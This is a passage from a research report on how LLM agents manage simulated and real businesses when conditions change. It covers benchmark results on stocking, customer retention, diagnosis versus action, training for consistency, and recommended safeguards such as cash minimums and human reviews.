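| Claude Opus 5.5 | 907 | 9,401 | −3,340 |
| Grok 4.7 | −4,722 | 5,711 | −9,939 |
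| GPT-6 Luna | −8,667 | −117 | −12,942 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule, which never adjusts to changed conditions, and none came within $3,000 of the scripted expert. Claude Opus 5.5 earned almost as much as the rule in normal quarters but lost money in changed ones. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon earned almost all of their advantage over the rule in changed quarters.

Both models had most of their cover in place by day 14, so neither seems to have depended on diagnosing the problem late in the quarter. Carbon had switched on cover for every account in both normal and customer-loss quarters. Astra had covered 94% of account products in customer-loss quarters and 78% in normal ones. Carbon's cover was a precaution, since it was the same whether or not the accounts reacted. Gemini 4 Argon also had full cover by day 14 but roughly broke even in changed quarters, so early cover wasn't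 enough by itself.

### Problems in the notes, but not in the orders

Bansal and colleagues studied nine of the models in more detail and found 136 cases in which an agent wrote a numerical demand forecast for a product. In 107 of these cases (79%), the agent stocked less than 60% of its own forecast. Accurate cash forecasts, such as those some models made in CEO-Bench, are therefore weak evidence that a model will prepare for what it expects.

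The agents seem to have stocked too little, even for food that spoils, where stocking less than the forecast can be sensible. All nine models bought 5% to 42% less produce than the fixed rule, and within every model, the runs that bought less also earned less. That correlation alone doesn't prove that buying more would have helped, because a business that has lost its customers both buys less and earns less.

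Replay provides stronger evidence. The simulator is deterministic once the random seed is fixed, so repeating an agent's decisions up to a certain morning recreates the exact situation it faced. Changing an order at that point leaves later random events the same. The test covered products that had been out of stock for at least 25% of a week's opening hours and for which the agent had written in its notes that more stock was needed. Astra raised its orders in 3 of 26 such cases and Sol in 5 of 24. Placing the orders from the notes raised the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, a large gain given that a competent buyer makes a profit of about 3% of sales.

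In one case, Astra recorded that broccoli had sold out on seven consecutive days and planned to "test a modest increase in its forecast". But it kept ordering far less than suppliers were offering, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

The agents also usually failed to protect their accounts. Accounts reacted to shortfalls in 323 quarters. Agents linked falling orders to their own short deliveries in writing in 69 of those quarters (21%), and they also protected all six accounts within three days of writing this in only 12 of the 323 (4%).

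The 4% figure overstates the gap between diagnosis and action, because most of the drop comes before the diagnosis. In 46 of the 162 customer-loss quarters, agents had no problem to diagnose because cover stayed at 100% from day 14. A better measure is how often agents acted within three days once they had diagnosed the problem, which was in 12 of 69 quarters, or 17%. Grok 4.7 accounts for 26 of the 69 and never acted within three days, even as orders from unprotected accounts fell by more than 80%. The other eight models acted within three days in 28% of their cases.

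Some delay before the diagnosis is reasonable, because cover is expensive and does nothing if the accounts don't react. When Bansal and colleagues told a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to keep cover on from the first day and to limit its stock, its profit rose by about $10,600 in customer-loss quarters but fell by about $9,300 in normal ones. A buyer that doesn't know which kind of quarter it is in could run a small test. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon covered two accounts on day 2 and compared them with the other four on day 10. Orders from those four had halved, so it covered them that morning.

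Grok, by contrast, decided in both the normal and customer-loss versions of one business to leave cover off until it saw shortfalls reduce demand. On day 89 of the customer-loss version, its notes still listed the accounts' sensitivity to shortfalls as unverified. At that point, the unprotected accounts were ordering 11% to 20% of their undamaged volume.

### Naming a problem is not a full diagnosis

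Researchers had already found a gap between knowing what to do and doing it in much simpler tasks. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B chose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. Before each choice, it scored every option, adding a bonus for those it had rarely tried. Such tests compare the choice with a known correct answer, but in a business the right response to a problem is less clear, and an agent can also do too much.

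Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, found errors in both directions. Their agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions change, including demand, port congestion and a supplier's health. It has to give a written reason for each order, and another model checks which problems the reason mentions. The agent's cost is then placed between two reference policies:

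skill = (rule's cost − agent's cost) / (rule's cost − solver's cost)

The rule orders up to a fixed target regardless of any warning signs. The solver receives the same weekly information as the agent and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A skill of 0 matches the fixed-target rule, and a skill of 1 matches the solver.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks with a stockout |
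|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse than a rule that ignored every symptom. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks because of a congested port. It ordered nothing by sea because it counted 104 units stuck behind the port as stock on the way. By contrast, after a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek locked in freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered another 80 units, when 117 were already in transit and weekly demand was about 20.

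These results don't fully separate noticing from acting. DeepSeek named the closure but could not determine how long it would last, and the right response depends on the duration. The solver is given the true probability that each condition will continue, while the agents get only a general description. The detection score also doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent that often lists possible problems will score well.

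The last column also doesn't measure how often agents failed to act. Every model had stockouts more often in weeks when it diagnosed the problem correctly than in weeks when it missed one. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severity, since serious problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. A stockout can also result from an order the agent placed weeks before it noticed the problem.

Missing information also complicates the findings of *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents run a simulated supermarket. In its best run, GPT-5.5 looked up all the information the researchers considered critical before 97% of its orders and price changes. Its prices were still 18% away from the estimated best ones on average, compared with 2% for a reference policy. Across all models, agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the one with the best quality 22%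 of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the step from evidence to action the clearest bottleneck. But the reference policy can read supplier quality directly, while agents have to infer it from returns and reviews, so they may have made some of the poor choices because they misjudged quality.

### Training an agent to keep a commitment

Bansal and colleagues, who work at the agent company Oro AI, also tried to train Qwen3.8-27B to act more consistently. They had earlier trained a related model, Qwen3.6-35B, to copy highly profitable runs, using 65,235 tool calls from them, but 17 of its 24 test runs ended early in errors such as badly formed tool calls. The public records of the profitable runs contained the agents' actions but not their private reasoning, which may explain why copying them worked so badly.

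For the new method, the researchers took a run by a stronger model and restored the situation on some morning between days 60 and 85. Qwen then played the rest of the quarter four times. An attempt scored 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Each attempt's weight in training was

(score − average score) / average score

If one of the four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 3 and each of the others gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that morning. Eight of the 16 mornings produced a mix of successes and failures.

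They then compared the trained and untrained models on a business neither had seen, with four quarters per version. Both models received the same instructions to cover every account from the first morning.

| Version | Untrained ($) | Trained ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −4,748 | −3,557 |
| Customer loss | −2,641 | −1,578 |
| Supplier shock | −10,564 | −8,352 |
| All 12 quarters | −5,984 | −4,495 |

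After training, the model kept to its commitments more consistently, switching protection off an average of once per quarter instead of 5.8 times. It had one quarter with a loss of more than $10,000, compared with three for the untrained model. The share of cases in which it recognised that sales understate demand when shelves are empty rose only from 84.7% to 85.6%. Training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour but not its diagnosis. However, the model's instructions already specified what to do, so this doesn't show that it learned to act on its own discoveries.

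The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. One supplier-shock quarter accounts for 60% of the improvement. In that quarter, the untrained model drew the wrong conclusion from a single normal onion order and switched cover off 31 times in two days. Without that quarter, the average gain would be about $650. On the business the researchers used for development, the untrained model earned slightly more than the trained one in the quarters it completed, but it failed to complete one quarter.

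Protecting the accounts also exposed the trained model's spending on expensive local purchases, which was $11,868 per quarter, almost three times Astra's. About 90% of that spending occurred when wholesalers had suitable goods on credit that the model hadn't bought. It held only 0.89 days of stock, but deliveries took 1.32 days on average, so it often ran out before new goods arrived. The model had been told to stock no more of a product than it could sell before the price was marked down, which probably contributed to the shortages because 12 of the 20 products were marked down after two days.

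The local purchases used up cash, and in 5 of the 12 quarters some of them failed for lack of funds. The model wrote in its notes that its worsening supplier cancelled 15% to 20% of the goods ordered, yet that supplier's share of its orders rose from 67% to 75% after day 21. The alternatives took two days to deliver, and the model didn't hold enough stock to wait.

### Which explanation fits?

Starting a fresh conversation each day may contribute, but it can't explain most of the gap, because the agent sees its notebook every morning. Astra's broccoli note contained both the diagnosis and the timid response. Losing notes can still do damage. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save more text than the notebook accepted at once and didn't correct the error. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving anything, and it earned far less in those runs than it usually did on the same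 tasks.

The gap between noticing and acting also appears within single decisions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, gave models a record of an agent's task so far, then asked factual questions about it and, separately, what the agent should do next. When GPT-6.1 chose the wrong action, it answered all the factual questions correctly 85% of the time. That share is high because GPT-6.1 made few factual errors in general, answering all the questions correctly in 94% of situations. Misreading did matter, since GPT-6.1 chose wrongly 30% of the time when it made a factual error and 10% of the time otherwise.

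Li and colleagues ran a second, more informative test, using situations in which the facts were enough to determine the right action. Some fast models, which choose without first reasoning in writing, could read every fact and choose perfectly when given a list of the facts, but did 20 to 45 percentage points worse when they had to do both from the full record. A simple program that combined the models' own answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

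Reasoning before acting can help with this kind of failure. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call a tool when they have correctly judged that they need one. When Qwen3-235B did not reason first, right judgement followed by wrong action was 43 percentage points more common than wrong judgement followed by right action. With reasoning, the difference was 2 points. There could still be many cases of both kinds when the difference is small. The SMB Bench models also failed to follow their notes even though they reasoned before acting.

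Another explanation is that an agent can ignore its own notes. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed a simulated start-up. On turn 7 it wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time, and on turn 8 it accepted four tasks. The harness keeps the last 20 turns and always shows the notes, so the model still had access to the rule. However, its instructions were to run several tasks at once when possible, so it may have followed those instructions over its own rule.

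In SMB Bench, restocking requires a new decision every morning, whereas cover stays on until the agent switches it off. If notes are easy to ignore, agents should find it harder to follow a restocking plan than to keep cover on. The results fit this, since the models that switched cover on early mostly left it on. But agents that had worked out why their customers were leaving rarely switched cover on at all, even though doing so takes only a few tool calls. Ignored notes don't explain that.

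Reluctance to spend would explain both failures. Extra stock and cover cost money immediately, while the benefits arrive weeks later or never appear in the records. Astra and Sol recorded reasons for holding back in 91 stocking decisions, so at least some of the small orders were deliberate. Lack of cash probably didn't hold back the best models, because none of their local purchases failed for lack of funds in the 27 quarters that Bansal and colleagues checked. But models aren't reluctant to spend in every task. DeepSeek overspent in STOCKTAKE, and most agents in the typhoon study ordered too much.

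Many agents never reached a diagnosis, mainly because they had difficulty tracing delayed effects to their causes. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it didn't switch on cover until day 71. More experience may not be enough to fix this. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the same complex game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from earlier attempts.

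The data therefore suggest that agents trace causes poorly before the diagnosis, and that after it they are reluctant to spend money and nothing makes them act on their notes. None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so how much each contributes is uncertain. Researchers could separate the last two by having the harness turn any order in the notes into a draft that the agent must confirm or cancel. If agents confirmed most of the drafts, the main problem would be that nothing had made them act on their notes, whereas if they cancelled most, it would more likely be reluctance to spend.

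## What follows for using agents where conditions change?

Several changes to agents have improved their results in simulations of changing conditions. Training on SMB Bench helped one model keep its commitments, and the memory component in LongBusBench helped another drop outdated advice. Researchers have also tried giving agents separate time to plan, handing daily decisions to ordinary software, and supplying records of similar past situations. Only a seasonal forecast applied by ordinary software has clearly improved foresight, and the gain was small.

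### A separate time for strategy

Agents may drift from their plans if they revise them while acting. In the March 2026 version of RetailBench, the supermarket simulation, Zhang and colleagues therefore split each day into two phases. In the first, the agent can study sales, stock and supplier prices and revise its strategy, but it can't place orders or change prices. In the second, it acts but can't rewrite the strategy. The instructions for the second phase still let it skip or add actions, so it doesn't have to follow the strategy exactly.

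They compared this with an agent that wrote a reflection at the end of each day. Across eight models, the store stayed open for an average of 56 days with the split and 51 with daily reflection, and the share of goods that expired unsold was 6.1% instead of 10.6%. The extra five days could be due to chance, since five models lasted longer with the split and three closed sooner. GPT-5.2 gained the most, 17 days, but its average equals its longest run, so it seems to have had only one run with each method.

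The stores did badly with either method. A store starts with 10,000 in cash, pays 250 a day in rent and closes after five missed payments in a row. If it never bought or sold anything, it would last about 45 days. In the hardest setting, with 50,000 in cash and rent of 1,000 a day, an idle store would last about 55 days, but the agents' stores lasted 45 on average. A hand-written policy that could read the simulator's hidden data kept its store open for 180 days in every setting.

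The split, if it helps at all, improves stability. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods only in the easiest setting, which has no news events and no changes in suppliers' prices and quality, so the agents had little to anticipate. The hardest setting includes news that affects demand and supply, but Zhang and colleagues think much of this news takes effect slowly, and many stores may have closed before it mattered.

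### Letting ordinary software place the orders

The ordering tests by Baek and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Flash forecast trends better than seasons, are part of a larger benchmark, InventoryBench. It has 1,320 problems, 720 with invented demand and 600 with H&M clothing sales. Orders arrive on schedule in two thirds of the problems. In the rest, each order is equally likely to take one, two or three weeks or never arrive, and the agent has to notice missing orders from its own stock figures.

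In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model only while designing an ordering system for this benchmark. Once the system is running, ordinary software forecasts demand and places every order. The researchers, who work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, wrote most of the software, and the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contributed two parts.

The first is a seasonal curve for each item of clothing. The model reads a description such as "winter coat" and estimates how demand will rise and fall over 52 weeks. The software makes one forecast that ignores the curve, one that applies it at half strength and one that applies it fully. It then gives more weight to whichever has predicted recent sales best, so a bad curve gradually loses its influence.

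The second part is an ordering rule for the problems in which shipments can disappear:

order = min{ max(θ·r − stock − goods on order, 0), c·r }

Here r is the forecast of weekly demand, θ is the number of weeks of demand to keep in stock or on order, and c is the most weeks of demand that one order can cover. Suppose r is 10, θ is 4 and c is 1.5. If stock and goods on order fall to 5 after a lost shipment, the firm is 35 short of its target of 40, but the cap limits the next order to 15. This prevents the large catch-up orders that some agents placed during the typhoon. The model proposed 52 changes to the ordering method over two rounds of search, and only one was kept in the final rule.

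The table shows average scores, where 1 is again the ideal. Gemini 3 Flash is the model used in the three rows where a model takes part in every order.

| Who decides | Orders arrive on schedule | Orders may get lost | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.590 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
| Model | 0.565 | 0.353 | 0.494 |
| Model forecasts, rule orders | 0.631 | 0.241 | 0.501 |
| Rule advises, model orders | 0.614 | 0.385 | 0.538 |
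| Fixed stock target, chosen with hindsight | 0.653 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| SabreAgent without the model's parts | 0.695 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Complete SabreAgent | 0.702 | 0.490 | 0.631 |

Most of SabreAgent's advantage comes from better ordinary software. The two language model components account for about 15% of its lead over the best earlier method. Even a fixed stock target for each product, chosen with hindsight, did better than every earlier method.

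The seasonal curve does improve foresight. Each clothing problem covers about a year, including the initial data, so the software never sees a season twice and can't learn the pattern from past sales. The curve raised the clothing score by about 0.018 on average, with a gain of 0.005 when orders arrived immediately and 0.025 when they took four weeks. Anticipation should help more when deliveries take longer, because a firm that has to order coats in October needs to know that they will sell in November.

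Liu and colleagues also returned the model to the daily decisions and let it adjust each order within limits. On a sample of 124 problems, this lowered the score on clothing by 0.030 when delivery took four weeks and raised it by 0.010 when orders could get lost. The other changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Using the model for daily decisions may therefore be worthwhile mainly when something happens that the rule doesn't allow for. In the bus study, the memory component also did better without an LLM making the final choice.

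Using the model only for design also takes far fewer calls to it: SabreAgent needed 674, while consulting the model before every order in the benchmark would take 64,200. But this approach works only if people can express the task as a formula and generate realistic practice problems. Buying stock meets those conditions better than running a whole company does. Liu and colleagues made two design choices after seeing some results from the test problems, so SabreAgent's score on entirely new problems might be somewhat lower.

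### Looking up similar cases

In *MultiHedge*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) gave GPT-4.1 market data and records of the most similar past situations before each day's decision. Each record includes what the system did and how it turned out. The system invests in Apple, Tesla and Nvidia shares and in options, contracts that can limit the loss when a share price falls. The initial records cover 2016 to 2020, and the test covers 2021 to 2023.

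| Investor | Largest fall from a peak | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with past cases | 16% | 152% |
| GPT-4o Mini with past cases | 20% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 with past cases and some randomness in its answers | 28% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 without past cases | 46% | 94% |
| Holding the shares throughout | 53% | 107% |

The smaller model with past cases had a much smaller fall than the larger model without them. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that memory matters more than model size for robustness, but the data support this only for one pair of models in one market history. A little randomness in GPT-4.1's answers increased the largest fall by more than switching to the smaller model did, so the comparison between the two models is especially uncertain.

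GPT-4.1's training text probably covers the test years, and Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that such leakage may affect the results. Leakage can't easily explain the benefit of the past cases, because GPT-4.1 had the same training in both versions of the system, but it could explain part of the system's lead over simple strategies. The choice of shares also matters, because an investor in 2021 didn't know that just holding these three would double their money by the end of 2023.

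The results show better control of losses, which could come from foresight or fast adaptation. In the paper's example, the system looks for similar cases after Nvidia's shares have already dropped 6.3% in a day, which is adaptation. A fixed rule also overrides the model after sharp losses, and Bańka and Chudziak don't report results without it. They could test for foresight by comparing how much protection the system held just before each large fall with how much it usually held.

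### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Trials with real businesses avoid the simplifications of a simulator, but so far they have been too short to include a regime shift. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three frontier models each started five businesses with real money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments and a website. The agents launched the businesses on 30 November 2026 and ran them for 77 hours without human help. They weren't allowed to contact strangers to find customers, and they had to deliver every product within 24 hours.

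| Model | Orders | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and the model with no sales had the smallest average loss. Astra spent an average of only $65 per business on advertising. It calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was still correct in this contest, because a business that did nothing would have lost nothing and finished first.

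Ranking businesses by profit over three days favours agents that spend little, because advertising costs money immediately, while customers may buy weeks later and return for years. Astra's low spending therefore can't show whether it would protect its cash in a downturn, since an agent that always spends little would look the same in good times and bad.

Trials this short almost never include a regime shift. In the two-regime model from the start of the report, good times have a 5% chance of ending each month, so the chance that they end within 77 hours is about 0.5%. The 15 businesses all share the same few days and the same economy, so running them together provides only one chance to observe a downturn. The trial would have to last about 14 months to have an even chance of including the end of good times. Every delivery was also due within 24 hours, so the agents had little reason to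 plan for long lead times.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial that lasted 72 hours and produced no revenue. Seven models each got $300 and a computer. Almost all chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent that sleeps this much in a longer deployment could miss the first signs of a change.

Other deployments have lasted longer. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put a version of Claude in charge. The shop lost money in its first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling goods at a large loss. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks of an AI-run café in Stockholm, which is too short a period to learn much about a downturn.

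Even if conditions had changed, these shops would make it hard to judge how well an agent had prepared. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. If such a shop survived a bad period, the staff might be the reason. There seems to be no published record of an LLM agent taking a real firm through a downturn on its own.

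### Why calm results can mislead

A firm that tries out an agent for a few months will probably do so in normal conditions, and the results can favour the agent that is least prepared for other conditions. In the earlier example, the firm earns 1 in each good month. Suppose one agent keeps no reserve and another keeps the full reserve of 34, which costs 0.34 a month in forgone earnings. After a good year, the first has earned 12 and the second about 8. If a year-long trial starts in good times, there is a 54% chance that no downturn occurs during it, so the unprepared agent would finish ahead in more than half of such trials. For a three-month trial, the chance of no downturn is 86%.

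The produce-buying agents in SMB Bench show the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $55 more on average than Gemini 4 Carbon in normal quarters, but about $10,200 less when customers or suppliers changed their behaviour. Results from normal quarters are therefore a poor way to choose between good agents, though they can help rule out weak ones, since GPT-6 Luna did worst of the models listed earlier in both conditions.

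### Many agents with the same model

A further risk appears when many firms use the same model. Suppose 100 firms each have a 20% chance of failing in a downturn. On average 20 will fail, however the failures are related. But the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( n·q·(1 − q)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ] )

where n is the number of firms, q is each firm's chance of failure and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is 4. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is 13. A bad outcome two standard deviations above the average then means 46 failures instead of 28. If all the agents shared one decisive flaw, either every firm would fail or none would.

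The typhoon study gives some evidence that agents on the same model make the same mistake. In the Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 chains, all four agents over-ordered after the warning. But agents on the same model don't always behave alike. In the lender simulation, GLM-5's five firms all faced the same economy, yet one did very well and the other four went bankrupt.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and react alike in a crisis, which would make shocks worse. It also warned that a weakness in a widely used model could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk. Both warnings describe possible outcomes, not observed behavior of LLM agents.

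Most of the simulations can't measure the risk of many similar agents acting at once. The lender simulation has only one firm raising money, and its requests don't affect the market. In a real funding squeeze, hundreds of lenders with similar agents might notice the same signal and ask for money in the same month. Each request would be sensible on its own, but investors might not be able to fund them all. Researchers could test this by running 50 lenders in one simulated market, first with all of them using the same model and then with a mix of models.

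### Practical consequences

The recommendations here are inferences from the simulations, and they still need testing in real firms.

A firm should test an agent in several simulated worlds before giving it control of a lot of money. Some should include downturns that vary in length and starting time, because repeating the same downturn would reveal less. Others should include false alarms and long calm periods, to show how much the agent's caution costs. If an agent fails in 20% of downturns, testing it in three different ones has about a 49% chance of revealing a failure, and testing it in ten has about an 89% chance.

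The firm should also set a minimum reserve outside the model. The harness can block optional spending that would take cash below the minimum and automatically request funds when cash gets close to it. This would have helped in the lender simulation, where GPT-5.4 described its cash as healthy one month before bankruptcy. The minimum should cover expected losses for as long as it takes to notice a downturn and obtain money. For the example firm, that is the reserve of 18 calculated earlier.

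The minimum also needs a rule for when the agent may spend below it, since a reserve nobody can spend is useless in a downturn. A person could approve withdrawals, or the harness could allow them once sales have fallen for a set time. Even a well-designed minimum will sometimes prevent spending that would have paid off, as Claude Fable 5's early spending did in CEO-Bench.

When a warning arrives, software should calculate how much to prepare. The model can read the notice and extract the probability, the dates and the likely loss. The software can then apply a formula and subtract what the firm already has in stock or on order. This should prevent most of the over-ordering seen in the typhoon study. The formula should give a larger amount for a firm that a single closure could bankrupt.

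But a formula can also be wrong. In InventoryBench, letting the standard rule place the orders worked well when deliveries arrived on schedule and badly when they got lost. A firm should therefore let the model or a person challenge the calculation when one of its assumptions fails, such as when a shipment is missing. Whoever challenges it should name the assumption, so that general unease about a warning isn't enough to change the order.

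Regular reviews can catch problems that an agent has stopped looking for. At each review, the agent could work out how long the firm's cash would last if sales fell by a third, and how long new money would take to arrive. If the agent can ask for money only at reviews, the firm needs a larger reserve to cover the time between them. Quarterly reviews could delay the example firm's request by up to three months, which would raise its minimum reserve from 18 to 24.

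What people do at a review matters too. Baek and colleagues had 69 volunteers in a class play three of the clothing problems with different kinds of help.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard rule alone | 0.376 |
| Model with the rule's advice, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person with the rule's advice | 0.466 |
| Model with the rule's advice, no person | 0.482 |
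| Person with advice from both the rule and the model | 0.534 |

Giving the model occasional guidance worked no better than giving it none, but people who made each decision with the model's advice did best. The guidance was optional and general, and the players had little experience, so this isn't strong evidence against reviews. But the result suggests that reviewers should look at specific decisions, such as whether to request $20 million this month, and be able to change them.

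Finally, a firm should compare the agent with a simple rule in each of these worlds. The rule should use only information the agent also has, and the firm should not tune it on the downturns used in the test. If the agent can't beat this rule after a shift, the firm can use the rule for routine decisions and the model to improve the rule between seasons, as SabreAgent does.

These measures could make firms behave alike. If all lenders used the same formula for their minimum reserves, they would request money at about the same time. Firms can reduce this risk by raising money well before they reach the minimum and by arranging credit lines in calm periods. A supervisor could also ask the firms it oversees which models and reserve rules they use, since a firm can't see how many others have made the same choices.

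### Reasons not to be too alarmed

Simple rules also fail when conditions change. The standard rule in InventoryBench did much worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone when orders could get lost, because the rule could not recognise a missing order. Baek and colleagues also found that the model's forecasts raised the rule's score after sudden changes in demand, from 0.774 to 0.800 when demand jumped and from 0.557 to 0.656 when it dropped. The forecasts slightly lowered the score when demand was stable, probably because the model sometimes treated noise as a change.

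People make many of the same mistakes as agents. Players in Sterman's supply-chain experiment also paid too little attention to goods in transit. A fair comparison therefore includes the managers an agent would replace or assist. But people clearly outperform agents in some simulations, including the lender simulation and MerchantBench.

The trial of 15 real businesses did not compare the agents with people. A person who had to invent a business, build a website and find customers in 77 hours without contacting anyone would probably have lost money too. An owner can also limit how much is at stake. In the trial, the worst business lost $503, and all 15 together lost about $2,700 of their $15,000.

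Models are also improving quickly, as Gemini's rising scores on the EconEvals pricing task showed. Many of the failures described in this section come from older models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, that newer ones have already replaced. Current models might do considerably better on the same tests.

Rapid change also causes problems for a firm that depends on an agent. A new version may hold more stock, take more risks or react differently to a warning, even if it is better on average. The firm would have to repeat its downturn tests before switching, and it may not have long to do so if the provider withdraws the old version. A rule that a model wrote in advance will keep working the same way, although someone still has to check that the conditions it was written for haven't changed.
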